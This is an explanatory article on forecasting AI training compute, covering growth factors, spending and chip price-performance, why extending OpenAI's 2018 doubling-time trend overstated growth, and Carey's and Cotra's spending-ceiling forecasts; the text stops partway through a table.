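# Can AI compute spending and hardware price trends last, and why do doubling-time forecasts overstate growth?

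## Which quantities does a forecast of AI compute combine?

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres. During training, these chips adjust a model's internal numbers using a large body of data. The finished model then runs on similar hardware to answer users' requests, a process called inference. The largest training machines contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

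Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better models. Forecasters therefore use future compute as one guide to future AI. Compute grows mainly because developers spend more and each dollar buys more computation. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and a smaller share to better hardware.

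### Units of computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5.0 × 10²⁶, or 24 times as much.

FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, for low-precision 8-bit numbers. It is slower with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven decimal digits. Because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format, comparisons between chips need a common format.

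Adding up different chips also requires a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts each type of chip by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

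The conversion relies on specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory, software and the connections between chips, which can improve at a different pace. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives an example from November 2026 in which the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Four meanings of "AI compute"

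Writers use "AI compute" for at least four quantities. The training compute of a single model is measured in FLOP. A company's capacity, the world's total capacity and the capacity added in a quarter are measured in H100-equivalents, because they describe how fast a set of chips could work at full speed.

A company's capacity is the compute it can use at a given date, which can differ widely from what it owns. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google owned roughly five million at that date, but its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used about 1.6 million. Much of the rest served cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems.

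The world's stock of AI compute is all the capacity in existence. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but some of those chips were not yet installed. About 16 million were working at the end of the year if chips take one quarter to come online, or about 12 million if they take two.

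Additions are the capacity that designers sell, or that data centres install, in a period. Cumulative sales rose from about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2025 to about 20 million at the end of December, so additions that quarter were roughly four million.

The stock is the sum of past additions minus retired chips, and it can grow at a very different rate from annual additions. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, as about 13 million H100-equivalents were added. If designers had sold another 13 million in 2026, additions would not have grown, but the stock would still have risen by two-thirds.

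Even careful publications can blur the distinction between the stock of computing capacity and sales of new capacity. Epoch AI reported that "total available computing capacity" had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which sounds like the stock. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the researchers fitted the trend to quarterly sales.

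### Growth factors and doubling times

A growth factor is what a quantity is multiplied by in a year. A doubling time expresses the same rate as the time the quantity takes to double. At a constant growth factor *g*, a quantity grows by *g* raised to the power *t*/12 in *t* months. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the conversion, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

**doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g***

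The doubling time in months is about 8.32 divided by ln *g*, where *g* is the annual growth factor. For a growth factor of 4, ln *g* is 1.386 and the doubling time is 6 months. A factor of 2.5 gives 9.1 months, and a factor of 1.49 gives 20.9 months, or about 1.7 years.

Applied to Epoch AI's estimates for single training runs and quarterly additions, and to its figures for OpenAI and the world's stock, the formula gives these doubling times:

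| Quantity | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's capacity | 2024 and 2025 | about 4 | 6 months |
| World's stock | 2025 | about 3 | 7.6 months |
| World's quarterly additions | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |

A forecaster who confused the top row with the bottom one would make a large error, because over five years an annual factor of 5 compounds to 3,125 and an annual factor of 2.5 to about 98.

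The estimated growth rate also depends on the period and sample. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 before settling at the later rate. For training compute since 2010, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives an annual growth factor of 4.1 for the most notable models (a doubling time of 5.9 months), while Epoch AI's regression on 428 notable models gives 4.7 (5.4 months).

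### Spending and price-performance

Price-performance is the computing performance that a dollar spent on hardware buys. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so each dollar bought about 76 billion 8-bit operations per second. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations, so its levels can't be compared with 8-bit ones.

To calculate average price-performance for a whole market, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Chips with large sales therefore count most. The average stays well below the best price-performance available because most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose profit margins are relatively high.

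The amount of compute that a buyer gets follows from an identity:

**compute bought = spending × price-performance**

The compute bought in a year is spending multiplied by price-performance, so their growth factors multiply too. Suppose spending rises by 70% in a year, roughly the recent pace at the largest cloud companies, and price-performance rises by 49%, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly gain since 2023. Compute bought then grows by a factor of 1.70 × 1.49, or about 2.5. This factor measures growth in the compute added each year, since a year's spending pays for that year's chips.

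Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The natural logarithm of 1.70, the growth factor for spending, is 0.53, and that of 1.49, the factor for price-performance, is 0.40. These add up to 0.93, which corresponds to a doubling time of just under nine months. Spending contributes 0.53 of the 0.93, or 57% of the growth. The separate doubling times, 15.7 months for spending and 20.9 for price-performance, can't be added or averaged to get the combined one.

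The identity holds only if both terms cover the same goods. Companies usually report capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Epoch AI warns that servers, the links between them and the buildings add substantially to the cost of the chips. If buildings take a growing share of capex, spending on chips rises more slowly than the total, and a forecast that multiplies total capex by chip price-performance is too high.

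Both terms must also be in the same kind of dollar, either nominal or inflation-adjusted. Nominal dollars are the sums people pay at the time. Inflation-adjusted dollars correct for the general rise in prices, usually with the Consumer Price Index, which tracks what American consumers pay. The 49% gain in price-performance is in constant 2025 dollars; in nominal dollars, Epoch AI puts it at 45%. Company accounts record nominal spending, so the consistent product is 1.70 × 1.45, or 2.47. Mixing the two kinds of dollar, as in the example above, adds less than 3% to the result for one year but would inflate a ten-year forecast by about 30%.

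### From capacity to a training run

Buying chips gives a developer a speed, in FLOP/s. How many FLOP go into one model depends on how the developer uses the chips:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips usually run below their peak because processors wait for data from memory. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an assumption of about one third from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra. At that rate, 10,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers would need about 37 days to perform the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4, or roughly twice as long with 16-bit numbers.

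By the same arithmetic, training one model may need only a small part of a company's capacity. At one-third utilisation, all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have performed the 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in about five days. In practice, a developer divides its chips among many uses. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

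A developer can therefore enlarge a training run without buying more chips. If it assigns twice as many of its chips to the run and lets them run twice as long, training compute quadruples. These gains are limited because a run can't use more chips than the company has, and a longer run delays the finished model.

Cotra's forecast also includes algorithmic progress. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that she multiplies the compute a developer can afford by an estimate of this progress to get "effective compute". Better algorithms achieve more with each FLOP but don't change the number of FLOP.

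### Buying and renting chips

A company that buys chips pays upfront and records the cost as capex, while one that rents them pays an hourly rate that must also cover electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

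For a company that rents its chips, the forecast uses the price of a chip-hour instead of the purchase price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024 this way. Anthropic was then spending on cloud compute at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year, and one H100-equivalent cost it about $1.95 an hour, or $17,000 a year. Dividing the annual spending by the annual cost of one H100-equivalent gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the same method gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million that Epoch AI derived from the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres.

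Chip rents and purchase prices can move in opposite directions. The average dollar spent on chips in 2025 bought 91% more performance than in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Yet hourly rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, as developers competed for scarce capacity. A forecast based only on purchase prices can therefore be wrong for a company that rents its chips.

Renting also creates a risk of double counting. When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, the purchase appears in Microsoft's capex and the rent in OpenAI's cloud bill. Both payments are for the same hardware, so a forecaster who added them would overstate global spending on compute.

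### Two forecasting methods

A direct extrapolation extends the past doubling time of compute into the future without accounting for what caused the growth. Another kind of forecast projects spending and price-performance separately and multiplies the results.

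## What goes wrong when a compute doubling time is extended into the future?

The best-known doubling time for training compute is 3.4 months, from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They based it on estimates of the training compute of 15 AI systems built since 2012. The post originally gave 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes. At either rate, compute grows more than tenfold in a year.

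### How OpenAI estimated the trend

Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to make an estimate. Where a paper described the model fully, they counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. For other systems, they estimated compute from the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation.

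OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, trained on two gaming chips for five to six days. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days from the training time and 0.0054 from a direct count of operations. It aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value.

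AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in October 2017, took more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. A figure of about 1,860 petaflop/s-days (1.6 × 10²³ FLOP) for AlphaGo Zero is consistent with that ratio, at 320,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez attributed the rise partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

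The post contained no forecast for a particular year. Amodei and Hernandez warned that no one can tell from past trends how long growth will last, and that cost would eventually limit it. They still thought it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". They considered the absolute limits far away because the largest training runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

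At a doubling time of 3.4 months, spending would soon reach those limits. If hardware prices stayed constant, it would grow from $5 million to $1 trillion in only five years, after 17.6 doublings.

### Extending the trend to 2025

Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, 93 months after AlphaGo Zero. With the doubling time first reported, 3.5 months, the calculation is:

**doublings = 93 / 3.5 = 26.6**

**growth = 2²⁶·⁶, or about 100 million**

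**forecast = 1.6 × 10²³ × 100 million = 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP**

That is about 32,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. OpenAI expressed the same trend in three slightly different ways, and the choice between them changes the result threefold:

| Version of the trend | Growth in 93 months | Forecast for July 2025 | Forecast divided by Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
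| Doubling every 3.4 months | 171 million | 2.8 × 10³¹ FLOP | 55,000 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 100 million | 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP | 32,000 |
| Tenfold growth each year | 56 million | 9.0 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 18,000 |

Training compute actually rose about 3,100-fold between the two systems, doubling every 8 months. Developers don't publish the compute of most large models, so another model may have been trained with more compute than Grok 4 by then. Even if it had used ten times as much, the forecast in the middle row would still have been 3,000 times too high.

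Direct extrapolation can also give forecasts that are far too low. OpenAI later added systems from 1959 to 2012 to its analysis, and their training compute had doubled about every two years. A forecaster who extended that older trend in 2012 would have expected training compute to rise sevenfold by the time of AlphaGo Zero. It rose 300,000-fold, about 43,000 times the forecast.

### What the extended trend would have cost

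In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated what developers would have to pay to stay on OpenAI's trend. They multiplied the compute of the largest model on the extended trend by the price of renting a Google TPU v3 chip, which was about $450 per petaflop/s-day at the chip's full advertised speed.

| Date | Cost of the largest training run | Equivalent |
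|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of the economy |
| June 2026 | Over $20 trillion | The entire output of the US economy |

The table assumes that hardware prices stay constant, but falling prices would only slightly delay the date when the cost passes US output. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, that date would be November 2026, five months later than with constant prices. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027.

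The delay is short because compute on the trend doubles 3.53 times a year. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, it offsets only 0.25 of those doublings, so costs double 3.28 times a year, or every 3.7 months. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, costs double every 4.0 months.

Lohn and Musser also compared the trend with the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and thought this estimate was probably too high. If the trend had held until the end of 2025, training one model would have occupied every data-centre chip in the world for three years.

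They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, while the trend implied 20,000 for that date. Soon after OpenAI's post, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) had considered whether such growth was affordable.

Epoch AI's later analysis of models released up to May 2024 also supports a break in the trend, with strong evidence that compute growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, before Lohn and Musser wrote. Growth may have been faster earlier because experiments were small compared with the compute already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

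Lohn and Musser were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on more compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* went further, suggesting that demand for the largest models was slowing. The old trend had ended, but compute kept growing fast. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, which implies a doubling time of just under six months over five years.

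### Faster compute growth implies lower returns

Many readers took OpenAI's trend as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was plausible in the near term. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could support the opposite conclusion.

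Garfinkel starts from the progress that people had already observed. If compute had grown faster than they thought, that progress had taken more compute, and each increase in compute had achieved less. He added that faster growth was also harder to sustain. Progress might therefore slow soon, at a lower level of capability than people expected.

OpenAI's figures show roughly how large this effect is. In five years, compute doubles 2.5 times if the doubling time is two years and nearly 18 times if it is 3.4 months. If compute caused all the progress in those years, each doubling contributed about a seventh as much as someone assuming the slower rate would have thought. Progress would then slow to about a seventh of its pace if compute went back to doubling every two years.

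Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields usually treat fast growth in research inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending has risen exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed steady. He saw no reason to treat AI differently without a clear argument.

Garfinkel also considered an argument for optimism. If AI needs a certain amount of compute to match the human brain, faster growth would get there sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. But a forecaster would have to know how much compute is needed, show that compute will reach that level before growth slows, and show that reaching it is nearly enough to build AI that matches the brain. He doubted that anyone could make all three parts convincing.

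His point about returns holds if compute is the main driver of progress, as OpenAI had assumed, but other changes can offset slower growth in compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests. Epoch AI finds that the best models have improved by 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, appeared. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. By then, training compute was growing much more slowly than in OpenAI's data, so AI progress did not simply slow along with it.

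### A surge within the fitted period

OpenAI's forecast would have failed mainly because growth slowed after the years in its sample. A growth rate can also mislead when the sample includes an unusual burst of growth, as two estimates of the world's new computing capacity from 2026 show.

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly chip sales since the start of 2022 and found an annual growth factor of 3.3, a doubling time of 7 months. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI published a new estimate, listed in its *Data Insights* as "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months". They used quarterly sales since 2024 and found an annual growth factor of about 2.5.

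Both estimates measure additions, and they differ mainly in the years they cover. The earlier one includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In Epoch AI's data, sales rose almost sixfold, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, they rose 2.9-fold, from 1.36 million to 3.89 million.

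A single unusual year can raise the average growth rate considerably. Suppose sales grow by a factor of 2.5 in each of three years and by a factor of 6 in a fourth. The average annual factor is the fourth root of 2.5³ × 6, or 3.1, which gives a doubling time of 7.3 months. A forecaster who extends that doubling time assumes that a similar surge will happen about once every four years.

The January data also lacked figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024. Epoch AI judged that this had a minimal effect on the growth rate, but the three companies account for about a quarter of the capacity in its table for the first quarter of 2024. Adding them partway through probably made the fitted line somewhat steeper.

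Most of the slowdown had happened by 2024, so the move from a 7-month to a 9-month doubling time doesn't mean that growth slowed between January and October 2026. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They might also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not reported any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

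A doubling time measured over a few months can be very misleading. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, shipments would double every three months. But the increase came partly from a switch to more powerful chips, which can't happen every quarter.

Leaving out 2023 is also a choice, and Epoch AI made it after seeing the data. If another product as popular as ChatGPT caused a new rush for chips, growth would be faster than the 9-month estimate implies. A forecaster who excludes a surge needs a reason to think it won't happen again.

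### Record-setting models

OpenAI selected systems that used a lot of compute for their time. This makes sense for measuring the frontier, but the resulting trend depends heavily on a few unusual projects. In June 2017, for example, Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design on which later language models build. It used only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, and OpenAI listed it separately among important results that used modest compute. Four months later, AlphaGo Zero used about 21,000 times as much.

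AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, used most of their compute to simulate games that served as training data. Epoch AI considers them so atypical that they "single-handedly warp the trend" at the frontier. Both date from 2017, near the end of OpenAI's data. An outlier there changes the slope of a fitted line much more than one in the middle.

The same two systems have the opposite effect on later estimates, because they raise the starting point. Epoch AI found that frontier training compute grew by a factor of 3.3 a year after about 2018 with them in the sample, and 4.2 without them. Over five years, these factors compound to 391 and 1,307, so including or excluding two systems can change a forecast more than threefold.

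Starting a forecast from a record-setting system also adds directly to the error. Lohn and Musser put OpenAI's trend at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Extending the trend back 31 months at the same rate gives about 36 petaflop/s-days for October 2017, so AlphaGo Zero used roughly 50 times the compute on the trend line. A forecast for July 2025 that started from the trend instead of AlphaGo Zero would have been about 1,000 times too high, rather than 55,000 times.

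To reduce the influence of outliers, Epoch AI now defines frontier models as those that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. Growth rates stayed relatively stable when it varied that number from one to 20. If training compute had grown fourfold each year from GPT-3 in 2020, it would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

Even a larger sample can include temporary growth. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, partly because these models started far behind the largest game-playing systems. After they caught up around 2020, growth among the largest language models slowed to a factor of about 5 a year. Extending the faster rate for another five years would give a forecast about 25 times as high as extending the slower rate.

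Trends in other quantities need the same care. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This matches the doubling time from January 2026 only by coincidence, since that figure is for chip sales everywhere rather than the biggest site in the world at each date.

### How errors in a growth rate compound

Each of these problems may change an estimated doubling time by only a few months, but the effect on a forecast grows every year. The ratio between two forecasts that start from the same level is:

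**ratio after *t* years = (*g*₁ / *g*₂)ᵗ**

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the two annual growth factors, such as 4 and 2.52 for doubling times of 6 and 9 months.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 9 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 102 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 10,300 | 102 |

After one year, the difference is small enough to disappear among the uncertainties in Epoch AI's estimates. After five, one forecast is ten times the other. The error doubles at a constant rate of its own:

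**1 / doubling time of the error = 1 / forecast doubling time − 1 / true doubling time**

If the forecast doubling time is 6 months and the actual one is 9, the error doubles every 18 months. For OpenAI's trend, the forecast doubling time was 3.4 months and the actual one was 8, so the error doubled every 5.9 months. A forecaster would have overestimated compute by a factor of four after one year and about 17 after two.

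Mistakes about the starting level don't compound in this way. If AlphaGo Zero took three times as much compute as OpenAI estimated, every later value on the trend would be three times as high, and the trend would reach any given level only 5.4 months earlier.

For this reason, Lohn and Musser could estimate fairly closely when the trend would end, even with rough data. If the supply of chips had been ten times their estimate, the trend would have exhausted it in December 2026 instead of December 2025. Fast exponential growth makes it easier to estimate when a trend will hit a limit, but harder to estimate how much compute there will be in a given year.

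Confidence intervals cover only part of this uncertainty. Epoch AI gave a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for its growth factor of 3.3. Over five years, the lower end compounds to 143-fold growth and the upper end to 1,159-fold, an eightfold range. Yet the later estimate of 2.5 lies outside the interval. The interval reflects how closely quarterly sales follow a straight line and assumes one constant growth rate for the whole period, so it does not account for the possibility that the rate has changed.

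Using only recent data reduces that problem but makes the estimate less precise. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found an annual growth factor of 4.4, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. After five years of compounding, the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 30,000. Even a better fit to past data would not show how long developers can keep raising their spending.

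## Why forecast spending and hardware prices separately?

The case for a separate forecast, one that projects spending and price-performance individually, starts from the identity that compute bought is the product of the two. Spending is itself a share of what the economy produces, so the identity also has a longer form:

**compute bought = economic output × share spent on AI compute × price-performance**

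The growth rate of compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of output, the share of output spent on compute, and price-performance. This is exact when each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor.

The share can't keep rising. An increase from 0.01% of output to 1% multiplies spending by 100, but a second increase of that size would take everything the economy produces. Long before then, AI compute would compete with wages, housing and health care. Once the share stops rising, spending grows only as fast as the economy, which leaves:

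**growth of compute = growth of output + growth of price-performance**

The argument implies that compute will lose whatever part of its growth came from the rising share. That doesn't mean compute will grow slowly, because price-performance depends on technology, and chip designers could improve their products faster or slower than they have so far.

Spending and price-performance also have largely different causes. Spending depends on what developers earn, how much investors will lend them and what returns both expect. Price-performance depends on chip design, manufacturing, number formats and sellers' profit margins. A stock market fall can cut spending within months without making chips slower, and a new generation of chips can raise price-performance while budgets stay flat.

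A combined doubling time hides this difference. Suppose compute doubles every six months in each of two industries, so it grows by a factor of 4 a year. In the first, spending grows by a factor of 2.72 a year and price-performance by 1.47. In the second, spending grows by 1.47 and price-performance by 2.72. Extrapolating the doubling time gives the same forecast for both. But if spending growth slows to 3% a year, roughly the growth rate of a healthy economy, and price-performance keeps improving at the same rate, compute will double every 20 months in the first industry and every 8 months in the second.

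Far below the ceiling, the two methods can give nearly the same forecast, and extending the combined trend is simpler. But a forecaster who extends it still needs to know how many years of growth remain.

### The time to a spending ceiling

A spending ceiling is the most that a company, a government or an economy could devote to AI compute. Let *S* be current spending and *a* its logarithmic growth rate. Let *K* be the current ceiling and *b* its growth rate. After *t* years, spending is *S*e^(*at*) and the ceiling is *K*e^(*bt*). Setting the two equal, taking logarithms and solving for the time *T* gives:

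**T = ln(K / S) / (a − b)**

For example, take a company that spends $10 billion a year and doubles its spending annually. It could afford at most $300 billion a year today, and that ceiling grows by 3% a year. The ceiling is 30 times current spending, and the natural logarithm of 30 is 3.40. The continuous growth rates are 0.693 for spending and 0.030 for the ceiling, a difference of 0.663. Spending therefore reaches the ceiling after *T* = 3.40 / 0.663, or 5.1 years.

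*T* depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so even a large mistake about the ceiling has a limited effect. Doubling the ceiling to $600 billion would give the company only one more year. A mistake about the growth rate matters more. If spending grew by 41% a year instead of 100%, it would double every two years and *T* would be 10.7 years.

The faster spending grows, the less extra time a higher spending ceiling gives it to keep growing. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. At those rates, doubling the ceiling would allow about six more months of growth for Anthropic and eight for OpenAI.

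*T* is the longest that growth can continue at its current rate. Companies would probably slow their spending as the cost became harder to bear, so they would reach the ceiling later than *T*, or never, but compute growth would fall before *T*. If the ceiling grows as fast as spending, the formula has no solution and spending never reaches the ceiling.

### Carey's estimate from 2018

Carey made this calculation for OpenAI's trend two months after OpenAI published it. He needed to know how much the largest experiment cost, how fast that cost was growing, and the most anyone could pay.

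Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million, including the preliminary runs. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, had said that the system trained on hardware worth up to $35 million, which other projects also used. Renting Google's chips at the public price would also have cost about $35 million, but Carey thought Google's internal costs were probably about a tenth of that.

OpenAI's 3.5-month doubling time means compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years. Data from AI Impacts, a research group, showed that the price of computation had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run, but only every 12 years more recently. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

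He considered two ceilings on spending. For private companies, he used $20 billion a year, roughly the research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government, he assumed 1% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's annual output), or $200 billion, by analogy with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. He also considered specialised hardware that would make computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the normal fall in prices.

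His arithmetic contains a small error. To combine the two trends, he subtracted a rate (orders of magnitude per year) from a time (years per order of magnitude). Subtracting one rate from the other shows that costs would rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. All his limits then arrive slightly sooner:

| Ceiling for one experiment | Carey's result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, private company | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
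| $200 billion, US government | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| $200 billion, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 years | 7.7 to 9.3 years |

The correction doesn't change Carey's conclusion that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. He said it could end sooner if AI research proved less useful than companies hoped.

Brockman had recently told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years with existing hardware technology. By Carey's estimates, private companies would have dropped out by then, and the government could have kept up for only about one more year.

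The government ceiling may have been too high, because the 1% figure for the Manhattan Project is its cost over three years as a share of a single year's GDP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the project's peak at 0.4% of GDP and NASA's peak during the Apollo programme at about 0.8%. With a ceiling of 0.4% instead of 1%, costs on the trend would reach the limit only five or six months sooner, because they rose so quickly.

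Economic growth would make just as little difference. Carey kept the ceiling constant, and letting it grow by 3% a year delays the date when spending reaches it by three to five weeks. Even if AI made the economy grow by 30% a year, far faster than any large economy has grown, spending would reach the government's limit only seven to eleven months later. Carey pointed out that output would have to grow about tenfold every year to sustain the trend for much more than a decade.

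### Cotra's forecast from 2020

Carey calculated when a trend would have to end. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead forecast how spending and hardware prices would change. She wanted to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the world economy.

Cotra forecast how much a developer would spend on the final training run of its largest model. She expected spending to reach $1 billion by 2025, doubling about every six months from 2020. She thought enthusiasm for AI would support runs costing a few hundred million dollars even if they earned little at first. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra's reasoning at length.

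For the years after 2025, Cotra estimated what a company could raise if it believed it could build transformative AI. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and market values close to $1 trillion. She thought one of them could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. A whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computing for its final training run, since it also includes staff, data and smaller experiments. She settled on $100 billion for the final run by 2040.

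Growth in spending from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years implies a doubling time of about 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. She then assumed growth would slow until spending reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. After that, spending would grow with the economy, at 3% a year.

If 1% of US output was about $250 billion in 2025 and grows by 3% a year, the formula implies that spending that doubles every 2.3 years would reach this cap around 2045. Without economic growth, spending would reach it about two years earlier. Economic growth matters much more here than in Carey's calculation because spending rises more slowly.

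For hardware, Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off before 2100, after a million-fold improvement. That is six orders of magnitude, half as many as the industry had achieved in the previous 60 years, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*.

The 2.5-year doubling time is a compromise between a faster, older trend and a slower, recent one. Progress had slowed between 2008 and 2018, perhaps because chip manufacturing was reaching diminishing returns. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through changes in the underlying technology. A technical adviser also told Cotra that Nvidia's new A100 chip was substantially better than its predecessor, which suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

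She also listed the improvements that she could foresee over about 20 years. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, they multiply to 144:

- More efficient transistors, the switches from which chips are built, would contribute a factor of 3.
- Chips designed for AI, with less precise arithmetic and faster movement of data, would contribute a factor of 6.
- Slower progress would let chip makers spread their research costs over more years, for a factor of 2.
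- Buyers could likewise use each chip for longer before replacing it, for another factor of 2.
- Larger production volumes and further optimisation would contribute a final factor of 2.

A 144-fold improvement in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, while her model's path gives a 256-fold improvement. The foreseeable gains therefore fall short of that path even before 2040. A million-fold improvement would require a further gain of about 7,000-fold from sources she could not identify precisely, though she mentioned optical computing, which uses light, as one candidate.

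In the model, spending and compute per dollar both follow logistic curves, which rise exponentially at first and then flatten. Combining the approximate rates for each period gives the growth of training compute:

| Period | Spending doubles every | Compute per dollar doubles every | Compute doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
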